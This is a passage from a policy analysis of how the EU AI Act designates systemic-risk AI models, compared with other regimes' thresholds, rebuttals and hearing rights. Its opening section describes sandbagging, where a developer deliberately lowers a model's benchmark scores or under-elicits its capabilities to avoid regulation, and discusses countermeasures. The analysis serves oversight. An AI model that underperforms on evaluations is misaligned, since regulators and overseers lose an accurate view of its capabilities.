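A provider can benefit from a low benchmark score when it submits a rebuttal or when the Commission considers designating its model under Annex XIII.

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways a developer can get a low score. In strategic underperformance, the developer makes the model worse, either on every test or only on the test that lowers the overall score most. In strategic under-elicitation, the developer leaves the model unchanged but runs the test in a way that does not bring out the model's full ability.

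The tiered testing procedure makes the first method easier. Model A scored 1.89 against a cut-off of 0.99, and would have to lose about 28 percentage points on GPQA-diamond to get below the cut-off through that test alone. But a model that scores under 65% on MMLU-Pro takes no further tests, and Model A could fall below that mark by losing only 11 points. A regulator could prevent this by giving all the tests to every model above the computing threshold.

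Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several countermeasures, which differ in how well they would probably work.

| Countermeasure | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Relying on the embarrassment of a low score | Strong if customers choose models by their scores, but weak if the developer can advertise better results from another set-up |
| Banning training on the test questions | Statistical checks or whistleblowers could expose crude cheating, but not a model that is deliberately weak in a whole subject |
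| Using hidden questions | Good against a model trained to fail the published ones, with the same gap |
| Prescribing exactly how to run each test | Good for question-and-answer tests, weaker for AI agents, whose results depend on their tools |
| Letting the regulator's result prevail if it is substantially better | Good against a badly run test, but not against a model that does badly for everyone |

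The hardest case is a model that has an ability but does not show it in tests. An evaluator with access to the weights could train the model a little on correct answers. If its score then jumped, it probably had the ability already. This takes more time and skill than running a benchmark, so the Commission might reserve it for models with odd scores, such as one that writes excellent software but fails simple programming tests.

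Embarrassment may be the strongest practical safeguard against developers understating their models' capabilities. If a developer tells the Commission that its model is mediocre but tells investors that it is among the best, its statements to investors are evidence against it.

### What happens at other thresholds

Research on French labour law shows how companies can respond to legal thresholds. Many of its rules begin when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size in data from 1995 to 2007. It estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Even a modest cost can therefore lead companies to stay below a threshold, or at least to report that they are below it.

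Under-reporting matters for a threshold that relies on self-reporting. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared the headcounts that French firms declared with payroll records. They concluded that under-reporting explained much of the cluster of firms at 49 employees. A developer's estimate of its FLOP is more like the declared headcount than the payroll record.

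The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set asset thresholds of $10 billion and $50 billion at which American banks faced extra rules. Banks just below these thresholds then grew more slowly, according to *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018). Banks publish audited accounts, which made it harder to misstate their size, so they limited their growth instead.

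AI developers have similar incentives to stay below the threshold, but competition on capability also pushes them to train larger models. A French firm with 49 employees can remain profitable for decades, while a developer whose model is a year behind may lose most of its customers. Clustering just below 10^25 FLOP is therefore most likely among second-tier models.

Nobody can yet properly test whether developers keep models just below the threshold. Using Epoch AI's public data, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and noted that many models had no public estimate. With so few models and such uncertain figures, a cluster just below the threshold would be almost impossible to see. A model that outsiders estimate at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could easily have used 9 × 10^24.

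### How much developers disclose

The figures are missing mostly because developers choose not to publish them. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100. The average was 58 the year before, but the questions had changed, so the two are not strictly comparable. Training computation was among the subjects the companies were least open about. Erben and colleagues found in the same year that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or computation.

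According to Willison (2025), Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs around $100 million. At that rate, $30 million would have paid for very roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the EU threshold.

In December 2026, the company said only that most of that year's models used at most 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish added that many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Neither statement identifies which models exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

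Anthropic and OpenAI also published data showing that their models' pre-training loss had fallen over the years. This loss measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data. The data show progress in pre-training but leave out reinforcement learning, and they do not show a regulator how much computation a model took.

If public estimates of computation are typically too high, as Anthropic says of its own models, the Commission will find it harder to catch false declarations by looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared computation. An honest developer with very efficient methods would look the same as one that had understated its total. The Commission can use the check to decide where to ask questions, but a good score doesn't prove that the declared FLOP count is wrong.

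### Known conduct and suspicion

As of early December 2026, no developer has been publicly shown to have hidden a model from the Commission, understated its training computation or kept a model small to avoid the systemic-risk class. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the secrecy around training means most of these actions would leave no public trace.

Some apparent avoidance has better explanations. Anthropic once supported a California threshold that would have excluded most of its 2026 models, but it has since recommended a lower one that would cover more of them. DeepSeek had only export-limited chips and a strong reason to save computation regardless of the EU's rules.

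Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025 is another doubtful example. PPC Land reported that Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter from more than 40 large European businesses asking the Commission to delay the rules. But refusing to sign does not take a model out of the systemic-risk class, and Meta did not hide that Llama 3.1 405B was far above the threshold, since its own publications show this.

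Meta's refusal to sign the Code shows that a company may accept closer supervision to keep more freedom over how it complies. The Commission expects providers that have not signed to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Reasons to report early

Reporting takes little work, because the developer needs the FLOP figure anyway to know whether it must report. The more demanding duties come with the model's systemic-risk status, which does not depend on the report. A developer that does the safety work but doesn't report therefore risks a fine and avoids almost no work.

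A developer that doesn't notify also loses its best chance to get its model out of the systemic-risk class. A rebuttal has to come with the notification, and the developer has no clear right to make one later. A developer with a mediocre model slightly above the threshold may well be better off reporting early with a good rebuttal than staying silent or training a smaller model.

Providers that cooperate can expect easier treatment. The AI Office encourages informal contact during training, partly so that models reach the market on time. For providers that follow the Code, the AI Office focuses on whether they keep their commitments. CSET expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

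New entrants have another reason to report. The Commission promised "particular consideration" to companies that had not placed a systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, especially so that they could release their models on time. To benefit, they were to tell the AI Office in advance how and when they would comply. These are often the smaller companies for which the formula makes not reporting look most attractive.

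## How other laws divide the decision between company and regulator

The AI Act's rule on rebuttals comes almost word for word from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest digital companies. Under that law and the Digital Services Act, companies supply figures and the Commission makes the designations. California, New York and South Korea mostly leave developers to work out whether AI rules apply to them. In American finance, a council of regulators makes the decision for each company.

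Each law has to specify whether the company or the regulator acts first, what triggers coverage, whether the company can contest its coverage, whether the regulator can cover a company or model that doesn't meet the trigger, and when the duties begin.

### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

A gatekeeper, in the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), is a company that controls an important route between businesses and their customers, for example through an app store or a search engine. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has:

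- turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states
- at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for that service
- user numbers at that level in each of the last three financial years

A company that meets all three conditions has two months to notify the Commission, compared with two weeks under the AI Act. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, and the company's duties begin six months after designation. When the law started to apply in May 2023, companies had until 3 July to notify, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Markets Act*. The Commission named the first gatekeepers on 5 September, but it writes that most changes in their behaviour became visible only in March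 2024.

The AI Act allows no such delay, and its duties apply as soon as a model passes 10^25 FLOP. The difference is reasonable because a dangerous model could do harm in its first week, while a few more months of unfair competition seldom endanger anyone. Gatekeepers also need time to redesign products that millions of people already use.

Annex XIII of the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act both use a threshold of 10,000 business users, but it is much easier to reach under Annex XIII, which counts businesses that simply have access to the model. The Digital Markets Act also requires 45 million end users and counts only active business users, meaning those that use the service to supply their own customers.

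Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company that meets the figures is presumed to be an important gateway, but it can argue in its notification that it exceptionally is not. If its arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission may reject them within 45 working days. If they do, it may open a longer market investigation. Apple notified Apple Ads and Apple Maps on 27 November 2025 and sent a rebuttal. On 5 February 2026 the Commission accepted that neither was an important gateway, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Apple owed no gatekeeper duties for either service during those ten weeks. An AI developer has to comply while it waits for the Commission's answer, which has no deadline.

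A company can also take a service out of the regime by changing it. Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace until fewer than 10,000 remained, and the Commission took the service off its list in April 2025, 13 months after Meta asked it to. An AI developer has no equivalent option once it has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### The cloud services that the figures missed

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure are the two largest cloud services in the EU, and together they hold about half of the world market. The Digital Markets Act covers cloud computing, but neither service met its thresholds. According to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026), they sell mainly through contracts with large organisations, which makes individual users difficult to count.

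Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission "shall" designate a company as a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, provides an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched position, even if it misses a threshold. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission "may" designate a model as presenting systemic risk but does not have to. Both laws list factors for the Commission to weigh but give no formula for weighing them.

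The Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on 18 November 2025. It sent the companies its provisional view in June 2026, based on their size, their customers' difficulty in switching and their long-held market position. It also considered their AI tools a decisive factor for customers choosing a cloud service, according to its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*. It designated both services on 8 December 2026, and the companies must comply by June 2027. The Commission had designated iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, in the same way in April 2024, after an investigation of almost eight months.

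If a company persistently fails to cooperate with such an investigation, the Commission may designate it based on the facts available. Article 52 of the AI Act has no such rule for a provider that withholds information about its model, although the Commission can fine the provider.

The cloud case also shows that designation is of limited use if the duties do not suit the newly designated service. Kirkwood notes that legislators wrote few of the gatekeeper rules with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law can address the sector's problems. Designating a popular but mediocre chatbot under the AI Act would raise the same difficulty.

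### User numbers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers illegal content and wider social harms on online services. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population. Since February 2023, services have had to publish their user numbers and update them at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *DSA* page. Even services far below the threshold must do this, so the Commission can see which ones are approaching it.

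The Commission then designates the services that have reached 45 million users. It does not have to show that a service is dangerous. The company can dispute the user count or the legal category, but it cannot argue that its service is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission cannot designate a service with 30 million users, however harmful it considers it. The duties begin four months after the company receives the decision, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

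This procedure can be quick. The Commission made its first 19 designations in April 2023, two months after the first user numbers came out. The online shop Shein opened its EU site to outside sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users the following February. The Commission designated it two months later. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) cites this case as evidence that the threshold works. The Commission was assessing its own procedure, but the dates support its conclusion.

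The published figures are only as reliable as the companies' counting. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the Commission lists the figures without endorsing the methods behind them. The gaming platform Roblox entered in August 2026 with 46.6 million users, so an overcount of 3.5% would have been enough to put it over the threshold. A company just below the threshold has an incentive to undercount.

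### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than Microsoft's Bing but less than half as many as Google Search. The designation brings extra duties from around the turn of the year, including assessing and reducing risks to elections, minors and mental health, and submitting to independent audits.

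In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million ChatGPT users, far above the Digital Services Act's threshold, so the main difficulty was how to classify the service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that the Commission hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, but that it was still unclear how a chatbot would fit the law's categories. The decision came about ten months after OpenAI published its figure. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can search the web while doing so. ESM3, the protein model, raises the same kind of classification problem under the AI Act.

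Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million are users of ChatGPT's search function, and that many people chat with ChatGPT without searching the web. The designation does not appear to separate the two functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a "related system" of the search engine, but the Commission has not yet settled this.

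The designation applies to the service and does not classify any of the models behind it under the AI Act. If OpenAI replaced its model with a much weaker one, ChatGPT would still be a very large search engine. But the published figure could help the Commission assess the Annex XIII criterion on end-users, although that criterion is based on registered users of a model and OpenAI counted monthly users of one function.

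OpenAI could also become a gatekeeper. The Digital Markets Act lists search engines among its services, though not chatbots, and Vermeulen and Lemoine no longer consider such a designation far-fetched. OpenAI would have to meet the user thresholds for three financial years in a row, or the Commission would have to use the slower route it used for the cloud services.

### Self-classification in California and New York

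*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to train one and intends to use that much. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

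All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers do not notify the state that they have crossed the threshold, and no official confirms it. Because the state makes no classification, there is no procedure for rebutting one.

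California learns more than the EU about the risks of models that developers use internally. Large frontier developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from such use. The EU's duty to notify applies only to models that the developer plans to put on the market.

The revenue condition spares small companies the heavier duties, but it also spares start-ups with rich investors and little revenue. A company that had raised $2 billion and earned $50 million a year could afford several training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at roughly $100 million each, and still have only the lighter duties.

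California's rule for counting computation may also cover more companies than intended. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that a developer applies to an existing model. Under a literal reading, a company that slightly adapts someone else's model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP might become a frontier developer. The EU's one-third test would exclude that company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models, but later amendments replaced this with California's revenue test. Unlike California, New York requires large frontier developers to register. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the state opened its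 registration portal on 10 November 2026, and neither the law nor the announcement names any company that must use it.

Registration gives the state a list of companies but not of models. The new oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

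Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). If a company's duties cost $5 million (an invented figure) and it risked a single $1 million fine, the formula for when staying silent saves money gives a threshold of 5 / (1 + 5), so the company would save money unless the chance of discovery exceeded 83%. The state might find several violations at once, but the deterrent is still far weaker for a large company than the EU's fine of 3% of turnover.

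California's SB 53 gives no official the power to add a model or developer below the threshold, and New York's law does not appear to either. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it. The EU can cover such models through its lower threshold or by designation, but to cover them in California, the legislature would have to change the definition. Lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need "additional legislation".

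### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. One part of this general AI law requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks over the whole life of very large AI systems and to report the results to the science ministry. The Act's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is.

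Passing the computation threshold is normally enough to bring a model under the rules in the EU, but in South Korea it is only one of the conditions. The extra conditions exclude harmless systems without the need for a rebuttal procedure, but they also give a developer more room to decide that its system is not covered. The ministry cannot use them to add a system below 10^26 FLOP. The government would have to amend the decree to do that.

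The Act separately defines "high-impact" AI by how people use a system, for example in health care or hiring. A company must itself check whether its product qualifies, and it can ask the ministry to confirm its conclusion. The EU's AI Act has no comparable procedure for a provider to get a binding answer on whether a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP meets the Annex XIII criteria.

The maximum fine for breaking the Korean rules is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law's first months therefore provide little evidence of whether companies classify themselves honestly.

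### The American council that designates firms one by one

The Dodd-Frank Act set asset thresholds for banks but not for other financial companies, such as insurers. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to handle those companies. The Council brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary, and it can place a company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure or activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

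Nonbank financial companies do not have to notify the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, and crossing a numerical threshold does not automatically lead to designation. At first the Council used a threshold of $50 billion in assets, along with measures of debt and derivatives, to choose which companies to examine. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the ten voting members, including the Treasury Secretary. A company can contest a proposed designation before the final vote and, if designated, must register with the Federal Reserve within 180 days of that vote.

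The Council has designated four companies under this power.

| Company | Designated | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|
| AIG (insurance) | July 2013 | The Council withdrew it in September 2017 |
| GE Capital (lending) | July 2013 | The Council withdrew it in June 2016, after the company had sold much of its business |
| Prudential Financial (insurance) | September 2013 | The Council withdrew it in October 2018 |
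| MetLife (insurance) | December 2014 | A federal court annulled it in March 2016 |

No company is still designated. GE Capital's removal can count as a success, because the company became smaller and less connected to the rest of the financial system. The empty list as a whole is harder to judge. Perhaps no other company deserved designation, or perhaps the Council became unwilling to designate. Its policy has changed with the government. In 2019, under President Trump, it decided to address risky activities across the industry before singling out companies, and in 2023, under President Biden, it dropped that order of priority.

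The Council's test covers how closely a company is connected to others. Hacker and colleagues regard such interactions as central to systemic risk in finance, and criticise the AI Act for focusing on single models' capabilities. A similar council for AI would want to know how many banks and hospitals depend on the same model, and what would happen if it failed in all of them on the same day. Annex XIII touches on this only through its two criteria on users.

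### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who acts first | Trigger | Can the company rebut? | Can the regulator go below the trigger? | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer notifies | More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes, on the Annex XIII criteria | When the model meets the condition, or when the provider learns of an Annex XIII designation |
| Digital Markets Act | Company notifies | Turnover or market value, plus user numbers over three years | Yes | Yes, after an investigation | Six months after designation |
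| Digital Services Act | Company publishes user numbers | 45 million monthly users | Only the count or the category | No | Four months after notice of designation |
| California, SB 53 | Developer classifies itself | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No procedure | No | When the developer meets the definition |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer classifies itself; large ones register | Same as California | No procedure | Apparently not | When the developer meets the definition, from 2027 |
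| South Korea, very large systems | Developer classifies itself | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on technology and risk | No procedure | No | When the system meets the conditions |
| US financial council | Council | Threat to financial stability, with no fixed figure | Yes, before the final vote | There is no fixed trigger | After the final decision |

### Self-notification and designation compared

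Self-notification works best when the company has the information that decides whether the rules apply, as an AI developer does with its FLOP count. Before a regulator can designate a model, it must find the model and obtain evidence about it. The Digital Services Act reduces this problem by making services publish their user numbers before they reach the threshold. If AI developers had to publish the training computation of every general-purpose model, the Commission and outside researchers could see which models were close to 10^25 FLOP. Developers would object that the figure is a trade secret, though a rounded figure would reveal less.

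Designations that depend on a number can take weeks, while those that depend on an overall judgement have taken much longer.

| Case | Starting point | Approximate time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shein, Digital Services Act | Company reported 108 million users | 2 months |
| Apple Ads and Maps, Digital Markets Act | Apple notified and sent a rebuttal | 10 weeks |
| ChatGPT, Digital Services Act | OpenAI reported about 120 million users | 10 months |
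| AWS and Azure, Digital Markets Act | Commission opened its investigations | 13 months |
| MetLife, US financial council | Council told the company of its detailed review | 17 months |

An AI model could fall well behind the frontier in 13 months. The Commission may be able to designate models faster than cloud services, since the AI Act requires no market investigation. For a new and dangerous model, notification during training is still much better protection than designation.

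Notification also takes less of the regulator's time, because each company does its own counting. The Commission spent over a year on two cloud cases, with help from the Dutch competition authority. The AI Office could not give every new model that much attention. But self-notification saves time only if companies are honest, and checking their figures would take up some of the staff time saved.

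A numerical threshold will miss whatever its drafters did not think to measure, as user counts missed the cloud services. Hacker and colleagues warn that computing thresholds may overlook smaller AI systems that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure. Designation can fill such gaps, as it did for AWS and Azure, but only if the regulator has the power to designate and uses it. California lacks this power, and the American council has not used its power since 2014.

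Fixed thresholds can also be too broad. Hacker and colleagues expect the AI Act's computing threshold to cover some models that took a lot of computation but play little role in society. As Apple's case shows, a rebuttal can remove them with modest effort if the regulator answers quickly. Designation should produce fewer such errors because the regulator has to examine each case and justify its decision. A rebuttal is less necessary under the Digital Services Act because its threshold measures reach and its duties concern harms that grow with reach.

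Companies can plan most easily around a number that they can calculate themselves and that seldom changes. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users is tied to the EU's population and changes only if the population grows or shrinks by at least 5%. Between 2020 and November 2025, the population grew by 2.7 million, well under 1%. The AI Act's threshold is less settled, and the Commission is reviewing it. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. It must aim for definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Training computation meets the first aim well, but outsiders cannot yet verify it.

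## What a developer is owed before and after a decision

Article 52 lets the Commission reject a provider's rebuttal or designate its model, but does not require it to hear the provider first. The right to be heard comes mainly from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds all EU institutions and protects companies as well as individuals. In a passage that Basilien-Gainche (2014) quotes, the Court of Justice says that under Article 41 an institution must hear a person before taking an individual measure that would adversely affect them, give reasons for its decision, and let them see their file within the limits of confidentiality and business secrecy.

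### A hearing before designation

Citing Article 41, the European Commission promises in its guidelines that before it rejects a rebuttal, it will give the provider access to the file and a draft decision letter to respond to. The guidelines' passage on designation contains no such promise.

The omission should make no difference. Mendes and Eckes (2011) quote case law under which the right to be heard "cannot be excluded or restricted by any legislative provision" and applies even when no rules govern the proceedings.

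Designating an unreported model under Article 52(1) can harm the provider even if, as the Commission might argue, the model was already in the class. In such a decision the Commission also finds that the provider broke its duty to notify, which exposes the provider to a fine. The hearing may be the provider's only chance to argue that its model is an exception, since a rebuttal has to come with a notification. Designation on the Annex XIII criteria harms the provider more clearly, because the decision itself creates the duties.

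The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights lists the court cases behind Article 41, and one of them resembles a designation. The Technical University of Munich wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope free of duty, and the Commission refused after consulting a group of experts. In 1991 the Court of Justice declared the decision invalid because the experts lacked the necessary technical knowledge, the university had no chance to put its case, and the Commission gave inadequate reasons. The Court considered such procedural guarantees even more important where the Commission has discretion, and Annex XIII gives it a great deal of discretion.

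### How long the provider has to reply

The Charter sets no minimum time for a reply, but Article 94 of the AI Act may set one. It gives providers of general-purpose models the rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a general law on checking products on the market. Under Article 18, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to respond before deciding. It must also state the exact grounds for its decision and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. In urgent cases, the authority may decide first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

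It is unsettled whether Article 94 covers designation, but the better reading is that it does. The main reason for doubt is that Article 94 is one of the Act's enforcement provisions, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* pairs it with a recital on investigating possible infringements. A developer whose model is below the threshold may not have infringed anything. However, Article 18 applies to any "measure, decision or order". Article 88, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires the Commission to take Article 94 into account when it supervises and enforces Chapter V, which includes Article 52.

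The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 covers only evaluations and fines, so it does not settle what a provider is owed when its model is designated. A provider facing a fine has much more precise rights.

| | Rejected rebuttal | Designation | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the provider learns of the case against it | Draft decision letter | No set form | Preliminary findings |
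| Minimum time to reply | Ten working days, if Article 94 applies | Ten working days, if Article 94 applies | 21 days |
| Form of the reply | Not specified | Not specified | In writing, up to 50 pages plus evidence |
| Access to the file | Under the Charter and the guidelines | Under the Charter | Under detailed rules, after the preliminary findings |

Whenever the Commission sets a time limit under the AI Act, the regulation requires it to consider whether the provider can exercise its right to be heard, and allows it to extend the limit on request. Invoking this provision might help a provider in a designation case, although the regulation's first article limits its scope to evaluations and fines.

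In July 2026, the legislators used the Digital Omnibus to add a new Article 75d, which gives rights of defence and access to the file to companies whose AI systems the AI Office supervises. They could have filled the gap for the designation of models at the same time, but they added nothing similar. A law cannot take away a Charter right by not mentioning it, even if the omission was deliberate, as the Commission could argue.

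### The letter to TikTok's owner

The Digital Markets Act did not require a hearing before designation either when the Commission designated TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a gatekeeper. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the Commission still sent ByteDance a letter with its preliminary views as a precaution, because Article 41 applied. *Batchelor v European Commission* (2026), an EU General Court judgment in a related case, states that ByteDance notified on 3 July 2023, the Commission sent the letter on 26 July, ByteDance replied on 2 August, and the Commission designated it on 5 September.

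ByteDance complained that the final decision contained five new facts, which the Commission had taken from online articles and blogs. The Commission answered that a letter sent so early could not have contained its full assessment. The General Court acknowledged that the Commission had not told ByteDance it believed the company had an "ecosystem" of services, but held that the decision's other grounds were sufficient. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court dismissed the whole case in July 2024, including the arguments about ByteDance's rights of defence. ByteDance appealed.

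The General Court also held that a company cannot raise rebuttal arguments in court that it did not first make to the Commission. If the courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, a provider will have to make its whole case in its rebuttal or reply, possibly before it knows all of the Commission's reasoning.

### Speed or procedure

The case for speed is strongest when the Commission designates a model based on the criteria. The provider has no systemic-risk duties until it learns of the decision, so a longer procedure delays them. A model may stay at the frontier for only a few months, and nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The Commission's power to order interim measures is only a partial remedy for the delay, because a provider whose model is below the threshold may not have broken the Act.

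But a hearing takes little of the total time. ByteDance's reply took one of the roughly nine weeks between its notification and its designation. A reply period of ten working days would have taken two weeks.

A hearing can also catch mistakes that the Commission would not notice. If the Commission relied on a figure as odd as the Llama 2 mathematics score in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, the developer would spot it at once. If a court annulled a designation because the Commission had skipped the hearing, the Commission would have to start again and lose far more than two weeks.

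A short hearing is therefore worth the delay in nearly every case. If a model could cause serious harm within days, the Commission could use Article 18's exception for urgent cases and hear the provider immediately after the decision.

### Evidence from whistleblowers and rivals

A provider can answer the case against it only if it knows the evidence, but some of that evidence may come from its own employees or its competitors. When a fine is at stake, the implementing regulation gives the provider every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full file, but they may not share the contents with the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if the likely harm to whoever supplied it outweighs its value to the defence.

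Designation raises the same problems but lacks these rules. Suppose an engineer tells the AI Office that a training run used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's whistleblower directive, which Article 87 extends to breaches of the AI Act, restricts disclosure of the engineer's identity. But if only five people knew the figure, disclosing the message could reveal who sent it. The Commission can largely avoid this by asking the provider for its computing records and basing the decision on the answer.

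Evidence from rivals is harder to replace. The Commission might use a competitor's unpublished test results to show that a model matches the most advanced ones, and the provider cannot check those results without seeing them. Outside experts could check them under the arrangement used for fines. The Commission could also rely on public benchmarks or run its own tests on both models, which would let the provider examine all the evidence.

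An alert from the scientific panel may also lead to a dispute over access. In fining cases, the file a provider can see excludes the panel's internal documents, and the regulation does not make clear whether an alert is one of them. If a designation rests on an alert, the Commission should at least disclose the panel's facts and reasons. Disclosure may give the provider its first chance to respond to them.

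Public-access law is a poor substitute for access to the file. A lawyer who represented ByteDance in court used that law to request the Commission's internal papers on the designation. The Commission found 15 documents and refused to release any, and the EU General Court held that the Commission had adequately explained its refusal.

### Reasons when the criteria have no weights

Under settled case law, the reasons for a decision must be clear enough for the company to understand them and for a court to review them, but they need not cover every relevant fact. The Commission does not have to calculate a total under Annex XIII, but it should explain what it found on each criterion, which findings were decisive and which models it used for comparison.

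If the Commission had designated DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, an adequate decision would have named the tests and their settings and compared the results with those of OpenAI's o1, rather than just calling the model highly capable. It would also have explained why the model's strong reasoning outweighed its training compute, which was below half the threshold, and its lack of tool use. To designate a mediocre chatbot with 30 million users, the Commission would have to explain why that reach gives the chatbot an impact equivalent to a leading model's.

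If the comparison depends on a rival's confidential scores, the Commission can describe them as a range or a rank in its decision. Describing the model only as "comparable to leading models" would be too vague, because the provider could not tell what it had to disprove.

### Trade secrets and the public

Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. It may request only data it strictly needs, and must delete them when that need ends. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act's documentation rules sort information by audience, so that the most sensitive information goes to the fewest people, who must keep it confidential. On the same principle, the public list would contain the names of models and providers, while FLOP figures and test results would stay with the Commission.

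Even a list of names can reveal information about training compute. Anyone who knows that a model entered the class through notification can infer that its training very probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could leave out how each model entered, although competitors would hardly be surprised to learn that a leading model used that much compute.

Companies may also claim too much as secret, a problem that Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) notes for the Act's transparency rules generally. In fining cases, the Commission can make a company justify its claim for each document, and can treat the information as non-confidential if the company doesn't. It could ask for similar justification before it keeps a model off the list.

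### Asking for reassessment

If the Commission designates a model on the criteria, the provider must wait at least six months after the decision before requesting a reassessment. Article 52(5), in the European Commission's online edition, requires the request to give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission designates the model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP on 1 October 2027, its developer can request a reassessment from 1 April 2028.

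Because the reasons must be new, reassessment does not correct mistakes in the original decision. A provider that thinks the Commission misread a benchmark has to go to court, and cannot wait six months to raise the issue in a reassessment request.

The Commission must take the request into account, but it can choose whether to reassess the model, and it has no deadline. Under the Digital Markets Act, Meta waited 13 months for an answer about Facebook Marketplace. If the Commission reassesses a model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The article sets no waiting period after a refusal to reassess, so the provider could apparently ask again immediately if it had new reasons.

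### A model that newer ones have overtaken

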